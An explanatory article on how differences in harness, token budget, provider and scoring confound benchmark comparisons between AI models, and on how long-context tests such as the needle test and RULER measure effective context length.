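# Nominal and effective specifications in comparisons of AI models

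## How a specification can mislead a comparison between models

An AI model's specifications are the figures and features its developer uses to describe it, such as how much text it accepts at once, how many parameters it has, and which tools it can use. Buyers, researchers and governments compare models by these specifications and by scores on standard tests, and both are easy to misread. A model may accept a very long document and still miss the relevant passage. Test scores depend on software and settings that differ between published figures, so a gap between two scores can come from the models, the settings, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

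### The basic terms

The models in question are large language models, which take in text and continue it. They process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token is roughly four characters of English, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), a guide for social scientists. But models split text into tokens differently, and the same passage in another language can have a very different token count.

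The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. It has to hold the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the results of web searches and usually the answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives the example of an application with a window of 8,192 tokens that reserves 1,500 for the answer and has 6,692 left for everything else. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the window of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 were for input and 128,000 for output, so the longest document it could take was about two thirds of the stated window.

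Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. For each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token in the window, which sets how much that earlier token contributes to the result. In the standard design, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text produces about four times as many pairs. This is a large part of why long windows require so much computation.

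Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Some models use only a fraction of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, an example from Barolo, has about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, as its name indicates. Compared with a model that uses all of its 8 billion parameters for each token, it is larger by total parameters but smaller by active parameters.

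A model on its own returns text and stops. A tool is something outside the model that it can use, such as a search engine, a file system or a program that runs code. The model can only write a request to use the tool; other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text. That software is called the harness, or scaffold. It also builds the model's prompts and determines when the work ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" more narrowly, to mean the instructions and tool descriptions rather than the loop that executes them, but notes that "harness" commonly means everything except the model. A model and a harness together make an agent. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for programming, is a harness built around Anthropic's own models.

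The token budget is the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on a benchmark.

### Nominal specifications and effective capability

A nominal specification is the advertised or configured value of a property, such as a one-million-token context window. Effective capability is what a model achieves on a stated task under stated conditions. A comparison misleads readers when they mistake a difference in nominal specification for a difference in effective capability.

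A context window is a limit on how much text a model will accept. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) observes that the length at which a model still works well is often much shorter. The actual limit may also be lower than advertised, because the company running the model can configure its servers to accept less. *You don't need long context* (2026) allows for this in its definition of window size.

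Two identical specifications can describe different capacities, even when both are accurate. For example, two models might each have a window of 128,000 tokens. If the first averages four characters per token on a certain collection of contracts and the second averages three, the first can take in 512,000 characters of them and the second 384,000, a quarter less. But if each contract is twenty pages long and the user submits them one at a time, neither window limits the work, and comparing window sizes doesn't show which model handles contracts better.

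Tools raise a similar problem. A model can search the web only if its harness provides a search engine, and the quality of the results depends partly on which search engine it provides.

### What a score depends on

A test score seems to avoid these difficulties, since it records what happened when somebody ran the model on real tasks. But nobody can run a model on nothing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the harness and j the method of scoring. A leaderboard reports S for one choice of c and j, and its readers then treat the result as a property of m alone. Two further conditions belong in the formula, the token budget and the provider, which is the company whose servers run the model:

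score = S(model, harness, budget, provider, scoring)

Each of the last four can change the result while the model stays the same. If a harness automatically repeats failed tool calls, a model that would otherwise have given up may succeed, and its score will partly reflect the harness. A tight budget can end an attempt when the model is halfway to a solution. Providers may cap the length of answers, or store the parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. For that reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to record which provider they used.

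Scoring is perhaps the least obvious of the four. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task on 75% of attempts and the tester allows three attempts. If one success is enough, the agent passes about 98% of the time. If all three attempts must succeed, the same agent passes about 42% of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the 42% figure to explain the stricter rule. Either rule can be sensible. A programmer who can test each proposed fix needs only one that works, while a customer-service department needs the agent to get it right every time.

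A confound is a difference in test conditions that readers can mistake for a difference between models. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a difference that belongs neither to the thing being compared nor to the conditions the tester varies on purpose. Whether a difference is a confound therefore depends on what is being compared. For example, a better harness confounds a comparison between models but not one between finished products, because the harness is part of the product.

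Published scores seldom come from tests run under the same conditions. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for such tests as "only beginning to emerge". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends that every report state at least the model version, the harness, the tools and permissions, the rules for retries and time limits, the agent's environment and, where available, the number of tokens used. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much of a gap in scores is due to the models.

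### An invented example

Suppose someone tests two models, A and B, on one benchmark with two harnesses, X and Y. The budget, the provider and the scoring stay the same throughout. The scores, out of 100, are these:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 64 | 66 |

The developer of A publishes only the result under Y, which is 70. The developer of B publishes only the result under X, which is 64. Anyone who puts the two announcements side by side will conclude that A leads by 6 points. With the full table, that gap comes apart as follows:

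70 − 64 = (60 − 64) + (70 − 60) = −4 + 10 = 6

The first bracket is the difference between the models under harness X, where A trails by 4. The second is A's gain from moving from X to Y, which is larger than A's apparent lead.

It is tempting to stop there and declare B the better model, robbed by an unfair test. But the same 6 points also come apart another way:

70 − 64 = (70 − 66) + (66 − 64) = 4 + 2 = 6

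If the models are instead compared under Y, A leads by 4, and the remaining 2 points are what B would have gained from Y. Both sums are correct, but they give different rankings of the models because harness Y adds 10 points to A's score and only 2 to B's. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Since B leads by 4 under X, no single ranking of the two models holds under both harnesses.

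If Y had added 2 points to each model's score, the confound would have been easy to correct. A would have scored 62 under Y, B would have led by 4 points under either harness, and a reader who knew how much Y added could have subtracted it from A's published score to recover the right answer. The interaction between harness and model rules out this correction, because you cannot infer how much a harness helps one model from how much it helps another.

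Averaging across the two harnesses does not produce a ranking either, because both models average 65. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, divide the variance of such a table (the average squared distance of the scores from their overall mean) into parts due to the model, the harness and the interaction between them. For these four scores the total variance is 13, of which the harness accounts for 9, the interaction for 4 and the model for 0. Yet anyone limited to one of the harnesses will find the models 4 points apart. The tie also depends on weighting the harnesses equally. If three quarters of the users work with Y, the weighted averages are 67.5 for A and 65.5 for B, and A is ahead again.

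Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider two ways of running the comparison sound. A tester can run every model in one harness and name that harness, or run every model in every harness and report the reversals in ranking along with the averages. Using a single harness takes fewer runs, but the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. In the example, a tester who chose X and a tester who chose Y would publish opposite rankings without either having made a mistake.

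### Three questions behind one comparison

People who ask which of two models is "better" may want to know different things, and the invented scores answer them differently.

Someone who wants to know which model is stronger needs to use the same harness, budget, provider and scoring for both, so that only the model changes. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, considers a standard harness usually enough for this and warns that tailoring the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult. The answer still depends on the conditions, with B stronger under X and A stronger under Y. These scores cannot show which model is stronger independently of any harness.

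A company choosing software wants to know which product works better. If A comes only with harness Y, and B only with harness X, then 70 against 64 is the right comparison and the 6-point lead is real. The harness belongs in the comparison because the company will use it. Zhu and colleagues draw an analogy to motor racing, where an engine test and a lap time are both valid measurements, but a faster lap does not prove a better engine. The tasks, scoring and spending limits must still match. If the spending limits differ, one product may score higher only because it cost more to run.

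The last question is the most a model could do in someone's hands. This matters most for safety, where the concern is a skilled and determined user who will not settle for the standard set-up. Testers therefore try to get the best out of the model, a process called elicitation, and may repeatedly rewrite the prompts to reduce refusals or misunderstandings. If the models share a prompt that suits one of them badly, the result reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable prompt, according to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide tells testers to make their adjustments on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, typically 20 to 30% of the total. Otherwise the score may partly reflect prompts tailored to the tasks being scored.

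For this purpose, the table gives lower bounds of 70 for A and 66 for B. A third harness might raise B's score to 75, and the four scores don't rule that out. Showing that B cannot reach 75 is much harder than showing that it can reach 66.

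## Four views of how models should be compared

Testers agree that a score depends on the harness, the budget, the provider and the scoring, but they disagree about how to handle this. Some use the same conditions for every model. Some give each model the conditions that suit it best. Others publish results across many conditions, and others pool so many published scores that the differences should matter little. Several organisations do more than one of these because they want to answer more than one question.

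### The same conditions for every model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, CAISI (2026) ran the agent tasks in one simple harness. It capped each attempt at 500,000 or one million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and weighted some kinds of token more heavily than others. It controlled the harness and budget "to ensure comparability" because it wanted to know how far the model trailed American ones.

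The case for this approach is that if only the model changes, any difference in results must come from the model or from chance. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reviewed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models they were interested in through the same harness. They built their own leaderboard, HAL, to provide more such comparisons, using 21,730 attempts by nine models. An outside tester can also choose the benchmarks before seeing any results, as CAISI did, which removes the temptation to report only the flattering ones.

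Evaluators still have to judge what counts as "the same". CAISI fixed the harness and the budget but used DeepSeek's recommended system prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Sometimes conditions are only nominally the same. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave models from three companies the same web-search tool, but the tool sent each query to the model provider's own search service where one existed.

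The main objection is that a shared harness may suit one model better than another. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. A starker case came in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. HAL had been using its own harness, CORE-Agent, for every model when the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports the results, which HAL's team checked. The exact figure for Opus 4.1 with Claude Code is from HAL's results page, *Claude Code*.

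| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 falls from first place to last. HAL's team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness could serve every model, but wrote that this may no longer hold. It was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. The team is now considering harnesses suited to particular models.

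Defenders of a shared harness can respond by citing *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the research organisation METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. It normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, and readers had suspected that these understated the models' abilities. When METR resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe only 14.5% of the time. METR found this unsurprising, because people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests leave the agent to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

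Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code in one comparison and nothing measurable in the other. How much a shared harness lowers a model's score evidently depends on the tasks and on which harness the testers share. METR's results don't fully support using a single harness either, because in its preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### Each model at its best

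Developers have a commercial reason to show their models in a good light, but a better reason is that training can accustom a model to particular tools and message formats. If a tester replaces them, some of the model's failures will come from the mismatch. An extreme case appears in the benchmark results of Epoch AI, which uses consistent settings across models. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing earns 25%. It scored below chance because answers in the wrong format earn nothing, so the 15% doesn't measure how much science the model knows.

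Much newer models also show large effects. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark when using MiniMax's own programming interface instead of the common one. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in an independent harness and 72 to 75% in xAI's own.

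Florian Brand and a co-author, who gave the advice about standard harnesses in an Epoch AI newsletter of personal views, recommend a different approach for measuring the most that the best current models can do. They write that "assessing frontier capabilities requires the usage of leading products like Claude Code". A test that limits models' performance cannot measure the most they can do, even if it limits them all equally.

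Their article also contains the main objection: a tailored harness can end up tailored to the test. An engineer who repeatedly changes a harness and keeps whatever raises the score will collect some changes that help only on those tasks. At worst, the harness contains the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that one harness in the official TAU-bench repository, written for that benchmark, included test examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

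The usual reply is to score on tasks that were not used for tuning. HAL can do this for CORE-Bench, which has a second set of papers that were never publicly identified. The plan was to use this set once an agent passed 80%, and Opus 4.5 did so after some grading errors were corrected. If it also does well on the second set, tuning to the first will be a poor explanation for its score.

Fresh tasks don't correct for unequal effort. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting harnesses to two of the models it was evaluating and did less for the others. Each score is still a valid lower bound on what the model can do, but the difference in engineering time may explain part of the gap between two models.

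### Scores that carry their conditions

A third group of researchers doubts that any one set of test conditions is right. They treat a score as a fact about the model and the conditions together, and want testers to publish the conditions with the score.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, make this case for token budgets. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. They liken a test with one small budget to examining a human expert "under severe time pressure", and they want testers to report a curve instead of a number. To draw one, the tester gives each attempt a very large budget and notes how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The height of the curve at any budget is then the average score over all attempts, counting an attempt as zero until it has reached that point:

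height at budget t = (sum of the scores reached within t tokens) ÷ (number of attempts)

If four of ten attempts succeed within a million tokens and three more succeed by ten million, the curve is at 40% at the first budget and 70% at the second. For McFadyen and colleagues, the high end of the curve indicates what a well-funded user could achieve, and the low end indicates what someone could do cheaply, which matters for misuse. In their own tests, larger budgets raised scores a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others, so a single score would have hidden more on some benchmarks than on others.

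Zhang and colleagues make the corresponding case for harnesses. They observe that people read the same agent score in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent that somebody might deploy. Without further information, they argue, only the last reading is well defined. They propose that every score come with a "Harness Card" describing where the agent runs, its tools, how the harness manages context, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks results, and what permissions it grants.

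They recommend grids with at least two models and two harnesses. They argue more broadly that harnesses often cause as much variation in scores as models do, or more, as happened in their own experiment. They limit this claim to long tasks with many steps and to models of similar strength, and they say it would be refuted by a grid on such tasks in which the models cause more variation than the harnesses.

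Some leaderboards already work this way. On a benchmark of code quality, the data company Snorkel AI lists the harness, its version and the effort setting beside each model. It lists two runs of GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex. On one of the measures, Astra solved 31.6% of checkpoints at the highest effort, for $3.87 each, and 29.1% at medium effort, for $1.33 each. The two runs also used different versions of Codex, so effort may not explain the whole gap. Readers could not have known this if Snorkel had published only the model's name. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page also gives results for a financial-modelling benchmark, on which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 7.9% in Claude Code. Astra scores twice that in Codex, at 15.8%, but the same 7.9% in ChatGPT.

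The objection is expense. HAL's runs cost about $40,000, mostly with only one or two harnesses per benchmark, and its authors skipped one model on one benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000. The number of runs in a grid is a product, so it grows quickly. Starace planned three harnesses, five models, 139 questions and three attempts at each:

3 × 5 × 139 × 3 = 6,255 runs

Technical failures reduced this to 5,907. Repeating the whole plan at four separate budgets would have taken 25,020.

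Part of the reply is that disclosure costs almost nothing, and that a curve like McFadyen and colleagues' doesn't require new runs for each budget. The curve may differ from what new runs would show if the harness gives the model its remaining token count, since a low count may change how the model works. Testers can also use fewer tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier ones had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and largely preserved the ranking. But the method predicts ranks much better than scores, so it should be more useful for checking whether a harness reverses the ranking of two models than for measuring how many points it adds.

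Another difficulty, which money doesn't solve, is choosing which harnesses go into the grid. The harness will seem to matter a great deal if the grid includes a deliberately bare one, but may seem to matter little if it includes only three polished ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are.

Both groups accept identical conditions for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues accept a single, named harness as a valid test. McFadyen and colleagues used one harness throughout and recommend equal budgets for tracking progress across generations of models. They add that comparable conditions do not guarantee that a test elicits a model's best performance.

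### Many scores in one index

A researcher can also estimate each model's general capability from a large collection of published scores, instead of controlling the conditions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give two reasons for this approach. Models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks within months or years, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. Also, two models can be compared directly only if somebody has run both on the same benchmark, and often nobody has. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

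The method assumes that each model m has a capability C, that each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and that the score depends on the distance between them:

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. It gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

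A hypothetical example shows how this links models that share no benchmark. Let α be 1, and suppose model B scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Since σ(1) is about 73% and σ(−1) is about 27%, B is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one. Model A was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark and one unit below B. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and also scored 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark and one unit above B. C is therefore two units more capable than A.

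Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, in that it should capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Some evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median for single benchmarks with enough data for the same analysis was 62%. Ndzomga found that, across eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, predictions of absolute scores got worse when the harness changed, but predictions of rank stayed reliable. Even when the overall order is stable, though, models close in rank can swap places, and these are often the models people want to compare.

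The objection is that pooling removes only errors that point in different directions, and Zhang and colleagues write that "harness contributions do not have zero mean". Suppose C earned its 50% in a specially built harness and would have scored 27% in the one B used. C then belongs level with B, and its lead over A is one unit rather than two. More benchmarks would help if C's other scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but not if C's developer uses a specially built harness every time, because a five-point advantage on each of twenty benchmarks is still five points on average.

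The Epoch index is vulnerable to this kind of error. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they take from outside sources generally do not come from a common harness. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, when a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different effort settings or providers, the index uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This follows the aim of testing each model at its best, but it also gives a model with results from more settings more chances at a high score.

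Epoch AI replies that it reduces the effect of flattering scores from developers by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable. Artificial Analysis goes further and runs every component benchmark itself, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. CAISI fits a similar statistical model to results on individual questions, all from runs with a controlled harness and budget. An index can therefore pool results statistically without using other people's scores, although an index from a single tester will share any bias in that tester's set-up.

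*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, provides one check on the Epoch index. When it replaced the Epoch index with Artificial Analysis's, the two main results it re-examined kept the same direction. This is reassuring about broad trends but provides little evidence about how two models a few points apart compare.

A separate complaint, which Ho and colleagues accept, is that one number cannot describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its index value predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, where Gemini models did better. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports a more extreme example from trying to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do nearly perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and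 close to chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the opposite. A single scale cannot rank people and models both ways, so the paper uses four. Ho and colleagues defend their single scale on the grounds that it is the simplest thing to try first and predicts most benchmark scores fairly well.

### Whether better models will make harnesses matter less

One view is that this problem may be temporary. A sufficiently capable model would manage its own context, detect its own mistakes and work with whatever tools it is given, so any reasonable harness would produce about the same score. Brand and his co-author partly support this view when they write that harnesses have a huge effect on agent benchmarks, "especially on weaker models".

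Zhang and colleagues give two answers. The first is that a model receives only the information the harness passes to it, and retains between steps only what the harness keeps. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but it cannot respond to an error message it never receives. The second is that harnesses have become more elaborate as models have improved, and that Anthropic has redesigned the parts of Claude Code rather than removing them. The first answer is sound for a harness that withholds something important, but it is weaker when comparing two good harnesses that both pass on the errors. The second shows that developers still find harnesses worth the work, but not that the choice of harness changes how models rank.

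Starace committed to the prediction in writing before collecting any data, then tested it by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. The prediction did fairly well on the easier tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model in the test, scored 23 points higher in the best harness than in the worst, while the three leading models gained between 4 and 13 points. The prediction failed on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model, varied by 28 points when Starace left out attempts affected by a software fault, and by 14 when those attempts counted as failures. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6. One of the three harnesses had different tools from the other two, so some of these gaps may be due to the tools rather than to how the harness organised the work.

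The CORE-Bench results also count against the prediction, since the same change of harness raised the newer Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by about 9. METR's results support it. On this evidence, the effect has not steadily faded as models improved, and it seems to depend at least as much on how well the model and harness fit together as on how strong the model is.

### The factual questions that divide the views

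Much of the disagreement is about purposes, and people with different purposes can all be right. The rest turns on facts.

If a change of harness or budget usually moves two models' scores by a similar amount and rarely reverses their ranking, testers can use one harness and one budget for all models with little risk of a misleading result, and the grids are mostly an expense. If reversals are common among models of similar strength, a ranking from one set of conditions is a poor guide to the ranking under any other.

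An estimate of what a model can do should include the gain from a tailored harness only to the extent that the gain carries over to tasks the harness's builders have never seen. The rest of the gain is specific to the test.

An index can rank models reliably despite a lot of random error in the published scores, but if the errors tend to favour the same developers, the ranking will favour them too.

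A low score under standard conditions can reassure people that a model is unable to do something only if nobody else could have got much better results from the model.

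## Does a long context window mean a model can use all of it?

How much of its context window a model can use depends on the task. In 2026, some models can find a distinctive fact almost anywhere in their windows, and one does nearly as well at a much harder kind of search. On tasks that require a model to combine many parts of the text, accuracy still falls as the text gets longer, and a good score on an easier test is weak evidence of how well a model will do.

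### The needle test

In November 2023 Greg Kamradt tested two models whose windows were long for the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (128,000 tokens) and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 (200,000). Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, released the code, and other people soon reran the test. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, sets out the steps of one rerun:

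1. Join together essays by the investor Paul Graham until they reach a chosen length. This is the haystack.
2. Insert an unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth. The needle here recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
3. Ask the model what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco is, and tell it to use only the supplied text.
4. Grade the answer, and repeat at other depths and lengths.

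In *LLM Context Length Testing*, Kamradt tested GPT-4 at 15 input lengths and 15 needle depths, and Claude 2.1 at 35 of each. GPT-4's recall began to fail in long inputs when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1's recall got steadily worse as the input grew. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reports that Claude's first losses came at about 24,000 tokens and that its recall dropped sharply at about 90,000, less than half the advertised window.

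Later models did much better, and developers began to publish the grids themselves. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) mentions the "now-familiar bright green rectangle" of perfect scores in the report on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Amazon used Kamradt's test for two of its Nova models, according to *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia), which introduces a leaderboard from Stanford. The test appeals to developers because it runs automatically at any length, up to the limit of the window, and because the grid's axis has the same units as the specification. A green rectangle 128,000 tokens wide shows only that the model can find one sentence that is unrelated to the text around it and shares several words with the question, but it is easily mistaken for proof that all 128,000 tokens work.

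### How one added sentence changed Claude 2.1's score

Anthropic repeated the test on Claude 2.1 and concluded that the model was often declining to answer, not failing to find the needle. Willison's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023) reports that when Anthropic ended the prompt with the opening words of the model's reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score on its evaluation rose from 27% to 98%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports the same figures, and both articles take them from Anthropic.

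The trick works because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a reply that begins with those words leads naturally to a quotation rather than a refusal. Anthropic traced the refusals to training meant to reduce inaccuracies, which had taught the model not to answer when a document gave too little support. In one of its examples, someone had inserted a sentence into a legal text declaring November 21 "National Needle Hunting Day". Claude 2.1 would not accept the holiday on the basis of that one stray sentence, which is arguably how a careful reader of legal documents should behave.

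Both runs used the same model and context window, so the 27% reflected both how much text Claude 2.1 could search and how willing it was to report what it found. A needle test may understate what a cautious model can retrieve, and that caution may be useful in ordinary work. According to AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, Anthropic found no such problem when the sentence was a natural part of the document.

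Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, length still matters. Claude 2.1 readily answered Kamradt's odd question when the haystack was short, so something about long inputs made it less likely to answer. A user who didn't know about the added sentence would also have got the 27% result on questions of this kind. The 98% figure is the better estimate of what the model could do, but 27% is the better forecast of what an ordinary user would have seen in 2023.

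Kim and colleagues later found a similar effect in other models. They changed the standard needle prompt to tell the model to answer "none" if the text contained no such number. Accuracy fell even in a version of the test where the number was always present, and it fell most in long inputs. A large share of the errors were reports that there was no needle, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high was particularly prone to this. The earlier prompts had implied that an answer existed, but people searching real documents often don't know whether one does. A lawyer who asks whether a contract contains a termination clause needs the model to answer correctly whether or not the clause is there.

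### RULER and the 85.6% threshold

By 2024 nearly every long-context model passed the basic needle test, so it no longer separated them. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a harder set of 13 tasks in four groups:

- Retrieval tasks add more needles. The model may have to pick one and ignore the others, or return them all.
- In the tracing task, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie scattered through the text. The model must list every variable whose value is 12345.
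- Aggregation tasks present a long list of words and require the most frequent ones.
- Question-answering tasks bury the passage containing the answer among unrelated passages from the same collection.

Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and averaged the 13 results. They then needed a rule for when an average was good enough. They chose 85.6%, the score of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on inputs of 4,000 tokens, which was the whole of its window. A model's effective length was the longest input at which its average stayed above that mark. This selection from their results gives scores in percent:

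| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 68.1 | 65.0 |

All 17 models claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten passed at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length tested. These models are long out of date, but the method is still the clearest example of how to measure effective length and of how much the result depends on the passing threshold.

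Suppose a model scores 96, 94, 91, 87, 84 and 78% at 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K. The effective length follows from the threshold:

| Threshold | Last score that passes | Effective length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 16K |
| 85.6% | 87% | 32K |
| 80% | 84% | 64K |

The scores don't change from row to row, but the effective length doubles each time. Because each test length is twice the one before, narrowly missing the threshold at one length halves the result. Llama 3.1 8B missed it at 64K by 0.9 points, so RULER gives it half the effective length of the 70B version, although the smaller model scored 10 points higher at 128K. Someone choosing between the two for 128,000-token documents would have picked the wrong one by relying on effective length.

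The average across tasks can hide just as much. If a model scored 100% on ten of the tasks and 40% on the other three, its average would be

(10 × 100 + 3 × 40) ÷ 13 ≈ 86.2%

and it would pass. Hsieh and colleagues found unevenness of this kind when they examined one model, Yi-34B, at up to 256,000 tokens. It was almost perfect on the basic needle test. When the whole haystack consisted of similar needles, it lost about 40 points. In a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was simply copied from the worked example in the prompt, which it never did with short inputs.

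Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that they had no easily graded realistic tasks to compare RULER with, so they could not confirm that tracing variables or counting words predicts how a model handles a real document. They recommended RULER as a set of "convenient behavioral checks" and preferred more realistic tests where those existed.

### Finding the passage and still failing

RULER's retrieval questions still repeat words from the needle. In NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, the questions share no words with the needle. For example, the text might mention that Marta's flat overlooks the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character lives in Paris. Matching words doesn't help here, so the model has to connect the tower to the city while searching. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites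 NoLiMa among the evidence that retrieval gets worse when the question and passage share few words.

The same year, Chroma, which makes database software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Its report, *Context Rot*, found that performance became "increasingly unreliable as input length grows", and warns readers not to assume that a model with near-perfect needle scores works equally well on every long task. The decline that RULER found in the models of 2024 therefore occurs in newer models too.

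Both studies leave open whether the models failed to find the right text or failed to use it. Du and colleagues tested the two separately. They split ordinary short problems into evidence and a question, then placed irrelevant text after the evidence and before the question. In one test, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. In the other, it had to solve the same problems.

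Llama-3.1-8B has a claimed context window of 128,000 tokens. In a test using 1,000 problems from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it recited 970 perfectly when they were 30,000 tokens long, as many as when they were short. However, its accuracy at solving the long versions was 24.2% lower. On a task that required adding three numbers from a list of fifty, its accuracy had already fallen by 59% from a baseline of 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score had fallen by 8%.

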